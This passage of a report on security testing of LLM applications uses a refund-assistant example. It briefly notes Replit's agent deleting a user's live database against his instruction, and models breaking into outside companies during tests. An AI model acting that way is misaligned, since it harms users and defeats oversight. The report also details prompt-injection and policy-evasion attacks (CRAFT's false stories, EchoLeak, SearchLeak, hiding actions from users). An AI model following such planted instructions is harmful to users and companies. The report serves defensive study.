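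The subtler attacks succeeded more often on every model. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, 3.2% of the ordinary attacks on language tasks succeeded, compared with 36.7% of those that sought a plausible wrong answer. An attacker targeting the refund assistant would probably also want a plausible wrong answer. If a receipt induces the assistant to pay $95 on a genuine $60 claim, the approval looks normal and passes the $100 check.

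Human attackers also succeed in steering agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. In one, the attacker had to make an agent sorting email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 140 independent tries.

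A clerk who reads only the case note would miss an attack that the agent hides. But Dziemian and colleagues caution that their rates are an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Contestants could read the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to cause, which a real attacker would have to find out or guess.

The latest models from the large developers do better, at least according to the developers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent samples of what the browser agent will encounter, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. But success rates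 depend heavily on the test. VentureBeat reports that a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in coding tasks, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on.

Newer models are not always safer, either. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that attacks compromised 26.3% of GPT-5's runs but only 8.4% of those by the smaller GPT-5 Nano. It also shows that an attack can do harm without reaching its goal. Only 8.4% of the attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but the share of user tasks it completed dropped from 75.0% to 52.6%. At the refund desk, with a drop like that, some honest customers' claims would go wrong because of text that someone else planted.

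### A customer who works around the policy

An attacker in the first position often doesn't need to plant instructions. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested agents against simulated customers who wanted something the policy forbade. It adapted the airline and shop scenarios from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described in the previous section.

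The CRAFT system divides the attack among several models. One reads the company's policy and picks out the rules that block the customer's request. A second plans a false story, and a third lists true facts that the customer should avoid mentioning. The last one talks to the agent and adjusts to its replies. A customer with a cheap ticket that the airline doesn't allow passengers to cancel might claim to have bought insurance, cite a medical reason, and never mention the type of ticket.

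Nakash and colleagues also changed the scoring. In τ-bench, an agent fails if it doesn't complete the task correctly, but an agent that gets confused and does nothing hasn't given the attacker anything. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. To find those actions, they ran an agent told to ignore the policy, compared its actions with the correct ones, and inspected the differences by hand. Of the 50 airline tasks, 20 contained a clear violation. The retailer could do the same by running old claims through a copy of its assistant that ignores the policy. Any claim that only this copy approves is a good test case, because the policy decides the outcome.

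With GPT-4o as both the agent and the attacker, the airline results were as follows.

| What the customer did | Forbidden action in a single run | In at least one of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Used CRAFT's plan | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Appealed to the agent's emotions | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Kept repeating the request | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Tried to override the agent's instructions | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Asked without any strategy | 42.5% | 60.0% |
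| Used a well-known jailbreak prompt | 35.0% | 50.0% |

The jailbreak, a prompt that tries to get a model to ignore its safety training, succeeded less often than simply asking. A test suite built from such prompts would have made this agent look safer than it was. Knowledge of the policy accounted for much of CRAFT's advantage. Its success rate fell to 55.0% without the model that selects the relevant rules, and to 46.6% without the model that plans the story. The last column shows the attacker's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because a dishonest customer needs only one success.

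The results were very different in the shop, where the researchers added a tool for verifying the customer's identity and a rule that the agent must do so before any sensitive action. CRAFT got GPT-4o to break that rule in only 2.5% of runs, but got Qwen2.5 70B to break it in 31.7%. One likely reason for the difference from the airline is that the identity rule requires a fixed step, while many airline rules depend on facts that the customer can lie about. A tester can therefore go through the retailer's policy and mark every condition that the assistant takes on the customer's word, such as "the zip was broken when it arrived" or "your colleague said it would be fine".

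This method is closer to business-rule testing than AgentDojo is. In AgentDojo, the attacker wants something unrelated to the user's task, such as emptying the account of a user who asked the assistant to pay a bill, so a tester can often recognise success without knowing the company's rules. CRAFT's customers make requests that would be normal from someone else. For example, the agent is supposed to cancel flights for passengers who really do have insurance. Each message is allowed and the tool call is well formed, so a tester can find the violation only by checking the policy and the booking record. The attack resembles the loyalty-points trick in OWASP's web testing guide, except that the customer gets past the rule by persuading the model.

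The percentages themselves probably won't carry over to a current application. All five models tested are old, and 20 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The attackers could also read the agent's whole policy. That would be unrealistic at many companies, but the refund assistant's policy is on a public web page.

### Three paths through enterprise software

The EchoLeak flaw affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe an attack that began with one email from outside the company and didn't require the victim to click on anything. Copilot retrieved the email as material for an answer, so the attacker's text entered the same prompt as private company data. The text steered Copilot into putting some of that data into a web address in its response, and a request to that address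 sent the data to the attacker.

Microsoft had two checks along this path, a classifier to detect injected instructions and a filter to remove links, and the attack got past both. It lacked a check that didn't depend on recognising an attack, such as a rule that a response can't trigger outside requests if its prompt contained both a stranger's text and private data. Willison (2025) makes a similar point in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. He had seen the same pattern in a dozen products, and calls the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". A tester can find this combination on a map of sources and sinks before writing any attacks.

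Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs, which found the flaw, told Microsoft about it in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished fixing it in May.

**SearchLeak.** A year later, the security firm Varonis found another way to steal data through Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists what an attacker could take, including emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. The attack started when the victim clicked a link to a genuine microsoft.com address. Copilot's enterprise search then ran with the attacker's instructions, although the victim had typed nothing.

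The rest of the path used two ordinary web flaws, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. One was a race condition in the code that cleans a response before the browser displays it, so the cleaning could fail depending on timing. The other was a server-side request forgery in Bing, a flaw that lets an attacker make a company's server contact an address the attacker chooses.

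Copilot did not ask the user to confirm a search that had come from a link, the cleaning could come too late, and Bing did not properly restrict the addresses it would contact. Security testers have long looked for the last two flaws in web applications. A test of the model's resistance to injection would have missed both. Conventional web testers might have rated them as minor because they wouldn't have connected them to a model with access to the victim's mailbox.

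SearchLeak also blurs the two positions, because an outsider wrote the instructions but they arrived as if the user had entered them. An application that trusts its user's requests more than its retrieved documents would have given the outsider's instructions that higher level of trust.

The third case, a travel agent, involves a wrong action as well as a leak. Microsoft Copilot Studio lets employees build agents without writing code. For *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable used it to build a travel agent that could create, look up and change bookings stored in a SharePoint list. They gave the agent restrictive instructions and filled the list with invented customers and card numbers.

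The agent was supposed to show customers one booking at a time. The researchers chose a lookup action that returns a single item, assuming this would enforce the limit. But when they asked for bookings 23 to 25, the agent ran the action three times and returned all three, including the card details. Nothing between the source (the customer's message) and the sink (the agent's reply) checked whether the person asking owned each booking. The request contained no trick, so an injection filter would have had nothing to detect.

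Tenable's researchers tried to get a free trip by using a prompt injection to make the agent call its update action and change the price from $1,000 to $0. Customers needed that action to change their dates or number of guests, but nothing limited which fields their requests could alter, so it could also write to the price field. The researchers stopped once the booking showed the new price. At a real travel company, later steps might still prevent the free trip, such as a payment system that recalculates the total or an employee who notices the zero.

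A tester could have found both problems with a substitution test, by sending the application a lookup for another customer's booking and then an update that sets the price to zero.

### Demonstrations and real victims

None of these three attacks has a known victim. Tenable attacked its own agent, which held only dummy data. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The evidence for SearchLeak is weaker. ThreatCluster, a site that summarises security news, says that Varonis published only a demonstration and that no one had observed real attacks.

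The accidents in the previous section did affect real people, including a passenger who paid too much and an investor who temporarily lost his database, but this doesn't show that accidents are more common than attacks. The passenger knew that he had lost money, whereas EchoLeak and SearchLeak were designed so that the victim would notice nothing. According to ThreatCluster, someone attacked through SearchLeak would have seen only that Copilot was thinking. Security companies also look for flaws to report them before criminals use them, so a successful search would produce a published demonstration with no victims.

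Microsoft's statement that it found no exploitation is still useful evidence, since Microsoft runs the service and can examine its records. The strength of that evidence depends on which records Microsoft kept and how well it could distinguish an attack from ordinary use, and a short statement doesn't specify either.

No published figure shows how often real attacks occur. The percentages from AgentDojo, the competition and CRAFT measure only how often an attacker succeeds, so a retailer also needs to know how many people try. Suppose 1% of the refund assistant's 20,000 annual requests come from customers who lie to get around the policy. The retailer would make 5 wrong decisions a year if these customers succeeded as rarely as CRAFT did against GPT-4o in the shop, and 140 if they succeeded as often as CRAFT did at the airline. Both numbers would double if the share were 2%.

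The retailer's history is a better guide for attackers in the first position. Customers already lied about returns when people made all the decisions, so past fraud cases give a starting estimate. The assistant may attract more attempts because it answers at any hour and never recognises a face. The retailer has no such history for planted text. It could search its stored messages and receipts for instructions addressed to a model, but this would find clumsy attempts and miss a plausible lie about a manager's promise.

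## When is a misaligned response an exploitable vulnerability?

Whether a forbidden refund is a security problem for the retailer depends on facts that do not appear in the refund assistant's response, such as who could have caused the payment and what they were entitled to. The assistant may give the same refund, with the same case note, to a customer who lies about a manager's promise and to a customer who misremembers one.

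An exploitable vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone deliberately cross a security boundary or cause an effect they aren't authorized to cause. A security boundary is a separation that a system's owner promises to enforce between what one party may see or do and what another may. For example, a boundary keeps customers from accessing each other's orders.

### Four questions about a finding

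A tester can classify a finding by asking four questions. They are a synthesis of several sources, which define their terms differently.

1. Does the response reach a sink?
2. Does the effect go beyond what the person behind it had the authority to cause?
3. Can someone bring it about deliberately?
4. Who suffers the harm?

The need for an effect comes from the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). The rules apply to organisations that add entries to the program's public catalogue of known security flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. These organisations should not call a behaviour a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a target less available. In an LLM application, a response can have such an impact only through a sink. The customer's screen is a sink because a reply can reveal data or persuade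 the reader to act.

The same rules define a vulnerability partly as something that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". A tester can check for this by asking whether the person whose text steered the response had the authority to take the resulting action, regardless of which account carried it out. The distinction between that person and the account comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a program that destroyed a file because a user with no right to touch it had typed its name.

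The question about deliberate use has two origins. The CVE Program counts only weaknesses that someone can exploit, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering attacks. But a tester who finds a weakness usually has no attacker's intentions to examine, and can only ask whether someone could cause the effect on purpose. That person need not be malicious. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a grey area in which casual users send hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. The paper also points out that an attacker who controls the route to a failure may be able to trigger it every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million times.

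A failure that nobody can control may still be exploitable, since someone can keep opening conversations until the assistant happens to mention another customer's order.

The question about harm also draws on Qi and colleagues, who write that safety work typically protects the outside world from a system, while security work protects the system from outsiders. A refund desk can fail at both, since a wrongful refusal hurts a customer and an undeserved payment hurts the retailer. If the effect reaches only the person who caused it, as when a customer tricks the assistant into refusing his own valid claim, it usually crosses no security boundary.

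### Four outcomes

The answers lead to four outcomes.

| Outcome | Effect through a sink? | Beyond the person's authority? | Can someone cause it deliberately? | Who suffers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned response with no effect | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | Nobody, or nobody much |
| Harmful malfunction without an attacker | Yes | No, or there is no person behind it | Not in a way that exceeds anyone's authority | Customers or the retailer |
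| Vulnerability exploited through the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, by steering the response | Someone other than the attacker |
| Ordinary software flaw | Yes, whatever the response | Yes | Yes, even without the model | Someone other than the attacker |

The tester needs the substitution test to separate the last two rows. If a request written by hand produces the forbidden effect with the model disconnected, the software has an ordinary flaw.

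NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* nearly merges those two rows. It compares attacks on models with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses crafted queries to extract a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that let strangers query it. NVIDIA argues that, similarly, a model that responds badly to a hostile prompt is applying its training as usual, and the application around it has failed to control who can ask what. The one exception NVIDIA considers is a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because that leaves a reproducible defect in a specific file.

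This is a good argument about where to look for a fix. Nearly every model can be persuaded, so reporting only that the refund assistant's model can be persuaded gives its developers nothing to fix. But testers still need both rows, because a substitution test can show that an ordinary flaw exists, while only live tests can measure how often a model is persuaded.

### Five refund findings

Suppose the assistant also writes the messages that customers receive, and a week of testing produces five findings.

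| Finding | Sink | Beyond the customer's authority? | Deliberate? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant calls a customer a scrounger | Customer's screen, and nothing follows | No | Perhaps | Misaligned response with no effect |
| It invents a 90-day return period for sale items | Customer's screen, then a purchase | No | Seldom | Harmful malfunction |
| It pays $90 to a customer who told a false story | Automatic payment | Testers disagree | Yes | Testers disagree |
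| It describes another customer's order | Customer's screen | Yes | Yes, if a request can trigger it | Vulnerability exploited through the model |
| The payment function never checks who is calling it | Payment | Yes | Yes, without the model | Ordinary software flaw |

The rude reply ranks at the bottom only while it stays private. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) counts reputational damage as harm and cites as an example Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Users fed it extremist messages without breaking into any server, and within hours it began posting hateful ones. Microsoft shut it down within a day. If the retailer let its assistant answer complaints on a public account, the same rude reply would be evidence of a vulnerability, because anyone who could provoke an insult could publish it under the retailer's name, which customers have no authority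 to do.

The invented policy resembles the Air Canada case, which OWASP describes as an AI failure rather than a traditional cyberattack. OWASP still lists the case under two entries of its Top 10, excessive agency and misinformation, and calls those entries vulnerabilities. Testers using OWASP's terms and testers using the CVE Program's can therefore agree on the facts of a case but disagree about whether to call it a vulnerability.

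A customer might also extract a false promise on purpose, by arguing with the assistant for an hour and saving the transcript. The tester should report a vulnerability if the retailer's procedure is to honour whatever the assistant has said, because the customer can then change the return policy without the authority to do so. The promise has little effect if a clerk can read it and refuse.

The disclosure of another customer's order needs further investigation because the model must have received the order to describe it. If a tester logged in as someone else can fetch the record directly from the database service, the application also has an ordinary flaw that NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* calls broken object level authorisation, meaning that it doesn't properly check whether a user may see a particular record. A better prompt might stop the model from repeating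 the record, but anyone who found another way to request it could still see it. The tester should report the two problems separately because the developers could fix one without fixing the other.

A malfunction can be more urgent than a vulnerability. If the leak had instead come from a rare mix-up that nobody could reproduce, the tester would probably have to call it a malfunction. The harm to the other customer's privacy would be just as great, and OWASP tells companies to consider immediately whether they must notify a regulator.

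The payment function is the simplest case. An intruder on the retailer's network could call it directly, so even a perfect model would not make it safer. How serious this is depends on who can reach the function.

### Is a $90 lie an attack?

A customer drops a kettle, tells the assistant that it arrived broken, and receives $90. Testers can reasonably disagree about what they have found.

One side would call it fraud, because the customer was allowed to file a claim and the assistant was allowed to approve it. The lie gave the customer no new access, and a clerk would probably have believed it too. Retailers treat losses from such lies as a cost of having a returns policy.

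One could argue that this is a vulnerability because the customer had no right to the money, got it deliberately and could do it again. Qi and colleagues define a system's integrity as performing its intended function without unauthorised manipulation. They count evasion, in which someone alters an input so that a model makes a mistake, as an attack on integrity. A false story could fit that description. The answer depends on whether a refund policy is a security policy, which the CVE Program's phrase about explicit or implicit policies does not settle.

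The same payment can result from different weaknesses. If the customer says that the kettle arrived broken, neither the assistant nor a clerk can check, so the weakness is in the retailer's decision to take customers at their word. If the receipt shows that the kettle was bought three months ago and the customer talks the assistant out of the 30-day rule, the assistant had the evidence and failed to use it. If the customer writes that the system has already approved the claim and the assistant must record it as valid, the message is a prompt injection, which most security testers would call a vulnerability regardless of the amount.

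A sensible dividing line is whether the application already holds evidence against the customer's claim. A lie that contradicts the receipt, the sales record or the policy should fail, and a customer who can reliably make it succeed has found a vulnerability. If nothing on file contradicts the lie, it is ordinary fraud, but the retailer should still compare the assistant with its clerks before dismissing it. If clerks approve 30 out of 100 invented stories and the assistant approves 75, the retailer has made lying more profitable. Even with equal rates, the assistant could be easier to exploit, because it might miss forty identical stories in one night that a clerk might notice.

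Testers also disagree about how many times an attack must succeed to count as a finding. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* holds that a single failure shows that the failure is possible. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that problems in machine-learning models, unlike ordinary software flaws, have to meet thresholds of statistical validity. Both positions make sense for the refund assistant. One disclosure of a stranger's order is enough to start an investigation, but one refund approved because of a lie is weak evidence of a flaw, since an assistant that judges thousands of customers' stories will sometimes be wrong.

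### Rules that exist only in a prompt

NVISO built a small chatbot with three tools for reporting the weather, fetching documents and sending email. An administrator may use all three, but a test user may only ask about the weather. The application puts the user's role and permissions in front of each message and relies on the model to respect them, with no code to check whether the user may run a tool.

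NVISO then had one model write requests for forbidden actions and another grade the chatbot's responses. The grader marked 93.3% of the tests as passed, but a manual review found a failure it had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.7%. When the attacking model could keep revising its requests, the pass rate fell to 73.3%. NVISO does not give the number of tests, but the percentages match one, two and four failures out of 15. In one successful request, the user simply claimed to be new in procurement and asked for the suppliers' price sheets.

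NVISO treats the missing check as the vulnerability. That seems right, because the failure rate measures how easily someone can exploit the weakness, not whether it exists. Even if the chatbot had passed all 15 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still have been 18%.

A developer might object that a prompt never promised to enforce anything, and a CVE Program rule offers some support. Under that rule, getting past a detection mechanism should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a particular pattern and fails to. By analogy, an instruction in a prompt makes a bad response less likely, and someone who gets around it has not crossed a boundary. This argument is persuasive for an instruction to be polite or to avoid discussing competitors. It is much less persuasive for permissions, because an owner who gives users different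 roles has at least implicitly promised to keep those roles separate, and users cannot know that the only barrier is a sentence in a prompt.

The refund assistant's 30-day rule falls in between. It is a business rule, but it depends on two dates that code could compare, and a customer who gets around it receives money the retailer does not owe. A tester could reasonably report the missing comparison as a vulnerability. Deciding whether a scuffed shoe is faulty, by contrast, takes judgement, so a wrong decision is evidence about the assistant's error rate but does not reveal a missing check.

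### The confused deputy

An employee's email assistant can often read and send whatever the employee can. If it forwards a confidential file, every permission check succeeds, because the employee is allowed to forward that file. But if a stranger's email prompted the assistant to forward the file, the stranger has used the employee's authority.

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging information to a file they named. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the protected directory that held those statistics and the billing records. When one customer typed the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler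 had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills with debugging information. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm.

The code that wrote the debugging information was correct when its programmers wrote it. In Hardy's analysis, it became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on, the compiler ran with both the customer's authority and Tymshare's, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities.

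Hardy preferred a capability, which both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output there.

If the retailer rebuilt the refund assistant around tool calls, it could easily repeat Tymshare's mistake. If the payment service checked only the assistant's account, a customer could get a refund they weren't entitled to by supplying an order number, just as a Tymshare user could overwrite a file they had no permission to change by supplying its name.

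A language model makes the problem harder because it receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same input. Tymshare's compiler received its two file names separately, since a programmer had written one into the code and the customer typed the other. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore describes prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for today's agents, but The Record reports that the traditional remedies for confused deputies do not apply to LLMs. A capability can limit what the assistant can do, but it cannot show whose instructions the model is following. If the refund assistant held a capability for the current customer's orders only, it could not refund a stranger's order, but it could still overpay the current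 customer.

The tester therefore needs a record of everything the model read, because a log entry is not enough to classify an action. Suppose the email assistant forwards the same file on three days. On Monday the employee asked for it, so nobody exceeded their authority. On Tuesday the model misunderstood a request, which is a malfunction. On Wednesday the model followed instructions in a stranger's email, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak attack, so the company has a vulnerability. The log could show the same user, file and permission each time.

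### Damage without an attacker

Some of the worst effects happen without anyone directing the system to cause them. Replit's agent deleted its user's live database after he had told it to change nothing, and no outsider had steered it. The tester has nobody whose authority can be compared with the effect, so the deletion, however serious, was a harmful malfunction rather than an exploitable vulnerability. OWASP notes that an AI system's autonomy makes it harder to distinguish a software malfunction from someone's bad decision.

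But the accident also revealed a sink with no adequate check, so the tester next asks who else could reach it. If only the owner can write to the agent's sources, the problem remains a malfunction. If the agent also reads bug reports from the public, a stranger may be able to cause the same deletion, and the application has a vulnerability even if nobody has exploited it yet. Lin and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which attackers exploit an existing safety flaw. At the refund desk, a policy page that loads without its exclusions is a malfunction, but it becomes a vulnerability once a customer learns to cause it, perhaps by flooding the web server with requests just before filing a claim.

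The label can also depend on whose system the tester is examining. When AI developers' models broke into outside companies during tests this year, it was a malfunction for the developers but an intrusion for the companies, through weaknesses that a human attacker could also have used. Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are all human: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. It is hard to classify an incident by intent alone when the intruder may have had none, but asking whether someone could deliberately use the weakness gives a clear answer for the companies' systems.

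### Should safety and security findings be separate?

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* distinguishes security red teaming from content-based red teaming. Security red teaming tests whether attacks can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it typically needs people with a background in traditional security. Content-based red teaming tests whether someone can manipulate a model into breaking an explicit or implicit agreement about its behaviour, for instance by being offensive or making promises on its owner's behalf. It typically needs help from an ethics team, lawyers or similar specialists.

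The best reason for the division is that accidents and attacks call for different tools. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message sent over an unreliable line. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, reveals whether noise has corrupted it. But an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum, so protection against attackers requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a second model rereading each receipt would catch many totals that the refund assistant misread, but not a total that the customer had edited.

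Safety and security work also judge success differently. Qi and colleagues explain that safety work usually tries to reduce average harm, while security work tries to limit the worst case, so researchers may lose confidence in a defence after a single successful attack. A team that applied the security standard to everything might discard the second reading of receipts because a forger can beat it, even though it would prevent many honest mistakes.

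Mixing safety and security can also leave one of them neglected. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 models and found 299 uses of "safety" but only five of "security", none of them about attacks on AI. They also cite medical devices. Manufacturers in the United States already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity explicitly, and legislation followed in 2022.

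However, NVIDIA's division has a gap, because both halves require an adversary. When the assistant refunds an honest customer for a coat returned two months late, nobody has attacked the system or manipulated the model. A retailer that split all its testing between two teams using these definitions might find that neither had tested this case.

OWASP's incident guide defines an AI incident as any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to unintended, harmful or risk-raising outcomes. This covers both a chatbot that misleads a passenger and an email that steals data. Responders consider seven factors before they declare an incident. One is whether the cause was an attack or a malfunction, and others include how critical the system is, what happened to its data and how much harm could follow.

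OWASP lists signs for each layer of the system to help responders distinguish AI incidents from conventional intrusions. In live operation, for example, a model that unexpectedly reveals internal data suggests an AI compromise, while a program running without authorisation suggests a conventional one. These signs narrow down the possible causes but often can't establish which is correct. OWASP acknowledges that ambiguous wording in an innocent prompt can also lead to an incident, so the leak may not involve an attacker. The retailer has to stop the leak before it knows whether there was an attack, and a team responsible only for attacks might wait too long for confirmation before acting.

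Another reason Qi and colleagues give for managing safety and security together is that work on one can undo the other. An attacker can disable a safety measure. Conversely, adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile inputs so that it learns to resist them, can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. A refund assistant trained to distrust sad stories would probably turn away more honest customers, but a security team that counted only blocked attacks would record an improvement.

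The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Qi and colleagues want companies to state safety and security goals separately and then pursue both. Lin and colleagues insist on separate definitions but recommend a single framework for managing the risks, including red teams that look for both kinds of failure. NVIDIA mainly asks people to specify which kind of red teaming they mean, because audiences understand the term differently.

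For a retailer, the practical choice is probably to keep a single list of findings, with the outcome marked on each, and to have separate measures for accidents and attacks. The labels will change as testers learn more. The coat refund caused by a misread total would be listed as a malfunction. If a tester later found that customers could get the same result by submitting blurry photos of their receipts, it would become a vulnerability, and whoever investigated the original mistake would already know which part of the application to examine.

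## How do vendors and registries draw the line and rate severity?

A retailer can classify its own assistant's failures as it likes, but a tester who finds a flaw in Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude has to report it under the vendor's rules. Most of these rules come from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The rules also matter to a retailer that builds on one of these products, because they indicate which problems the vendor will accept responsibility for.

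### What four developers accept

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a severity scale to give outside researchers and the company's engineers common terms for discussing impact. In the version in force in June 2026, Microsoft treats prompt injection as a serious security flaw if it lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf. Microsoft classifies content problems, such as hate speech or deceptive text about an election, only as in or out of scope for investigation and gives them no severity rating. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, does not normally pay for content problems, but researchers can report them as "AI derived harm".

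Google started a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask people to report unsafe content through each product's feedback function. The function records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

Press accounts of Google's bug bounty rules seem to conflict, but they are compatible if Google pays for some effects of prompt injection and not for injection as such. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. heise's *Google* reports that injections qualify if the victim can't see them and they change the victim's account, as when a doctored calendar entry opens someone's smart shutters. Google's older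 rules made a similar distinction by accepting injections into tools whose responses drive decisions that directly affect victims (Google, 2023). That criterion is close to a definition of a control-flow flaw.

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that could cause real harm even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities. Its staff can move a report between this programme and the older security bounty. Under a policy dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic limits its main bounty to flaws in its code and infrastructure, and asks people to email jailbreaks and other safety concerns to a separate address. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), last updated that February, makes the same division.

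| Company | Security flaw | Sent to another channel | Normally refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Injection that affects someone other than the attacker | Harmful or false content | Leaks of the system prompt, and code that the model only pretends to run |
| Google | Unauthorised changes to a victim's account, or theft of data | Jailbreaks and unsafe content | Payment for content problems |
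| OpenAI | Access beyond a user's permissions | Hijacked agents and other harmful actions by agents, which the safety bounty covers | Jailbreaks that only produce rude or easily found text |
| Anthropic | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | Effects of a mode in which the user lets the model edit files without asking |

All four companies separate what a model writes from what happens to somebody as a result, and none of them considers whether the response was misaligned. The refund for the late coat would fit badly in most of these programmes, even if a vendor ran the refund desk itself, because no attacker took part and no customer lost data. OpenAI comes closest to covering it, because one of its categories is any potentially harmful action by one of its agents if the harm is plausible and material. The wording of that category doesn't require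 an attacker.

Bounties don't consistently pay more for security flaws than for safety flaws. OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts, if it extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In Microsoft's Copilot bounty, a critical code-injection flaw can earn $30,000, but critical "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection, earns at most $8,000, so a researcher motivated by money would look for conventional flaws around the model first.

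### Reports that companies turn away

A company that refuses to pay for a report doesn't necessarily consider the problem harmless. Microsoft typically pays nothing for reports of patterns it is already working to mitigate broadly. Anthropic is working on a general fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and warns that it will probably close reports of them as duplicates in the meantime. Such a reply doesn't invalidate the tester's finding or remove the risk to companies that use the product.

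Vendors also reject reports when they think the user has accepted the risk. If a Claude Code user turns on automatic acceptance of edits and other software then runs a file that the agent changed, Anthropic holds the user responsible. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a similar response from the vendor of a coding assistant. The attacker's instructions were in a file name, and the vendor replied that Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project, should handle the problem. Tenable had needed four weeks to find a channel that would accept the report.

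This is reasonable if the user understands the choice. But a programmer who agrees to open a project hasn't really agreed to let the tool follow instructions in the project's file names, just as the clerk who presses "approve" on a $240 refund hasn't agreed to whatever a script in the case note might do. When a vendor relies on consent, a tester should check what the screen shows the user when they give it.

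During a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft offered rewards for flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot but excluded flaws in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation". The travel agent that Tenable built in Copilot Studio, with its unprotected price field, fits that description. If the retailer built its refund assistant in Copilot Studio, the retailer would be responsible for a missing check before the payment, and its own testers would have to find it.

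OpenAI's safety bounty also requires an attack that hijacks a victim's agent to work at least 50% of the time. This spares reviewers from investigating results they can't reproduce, but it excludes attacks that succeed less often and are still dangerous because an attacker can keep repeating them. It is also hard to tell from a few runs whether an attack meets the threshold, since five successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

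### The dispute over four Copilot reports

In January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. The security company TecnetOne says the argument that followed was over whether such behaviour is a flaw or a known limitation of language models.

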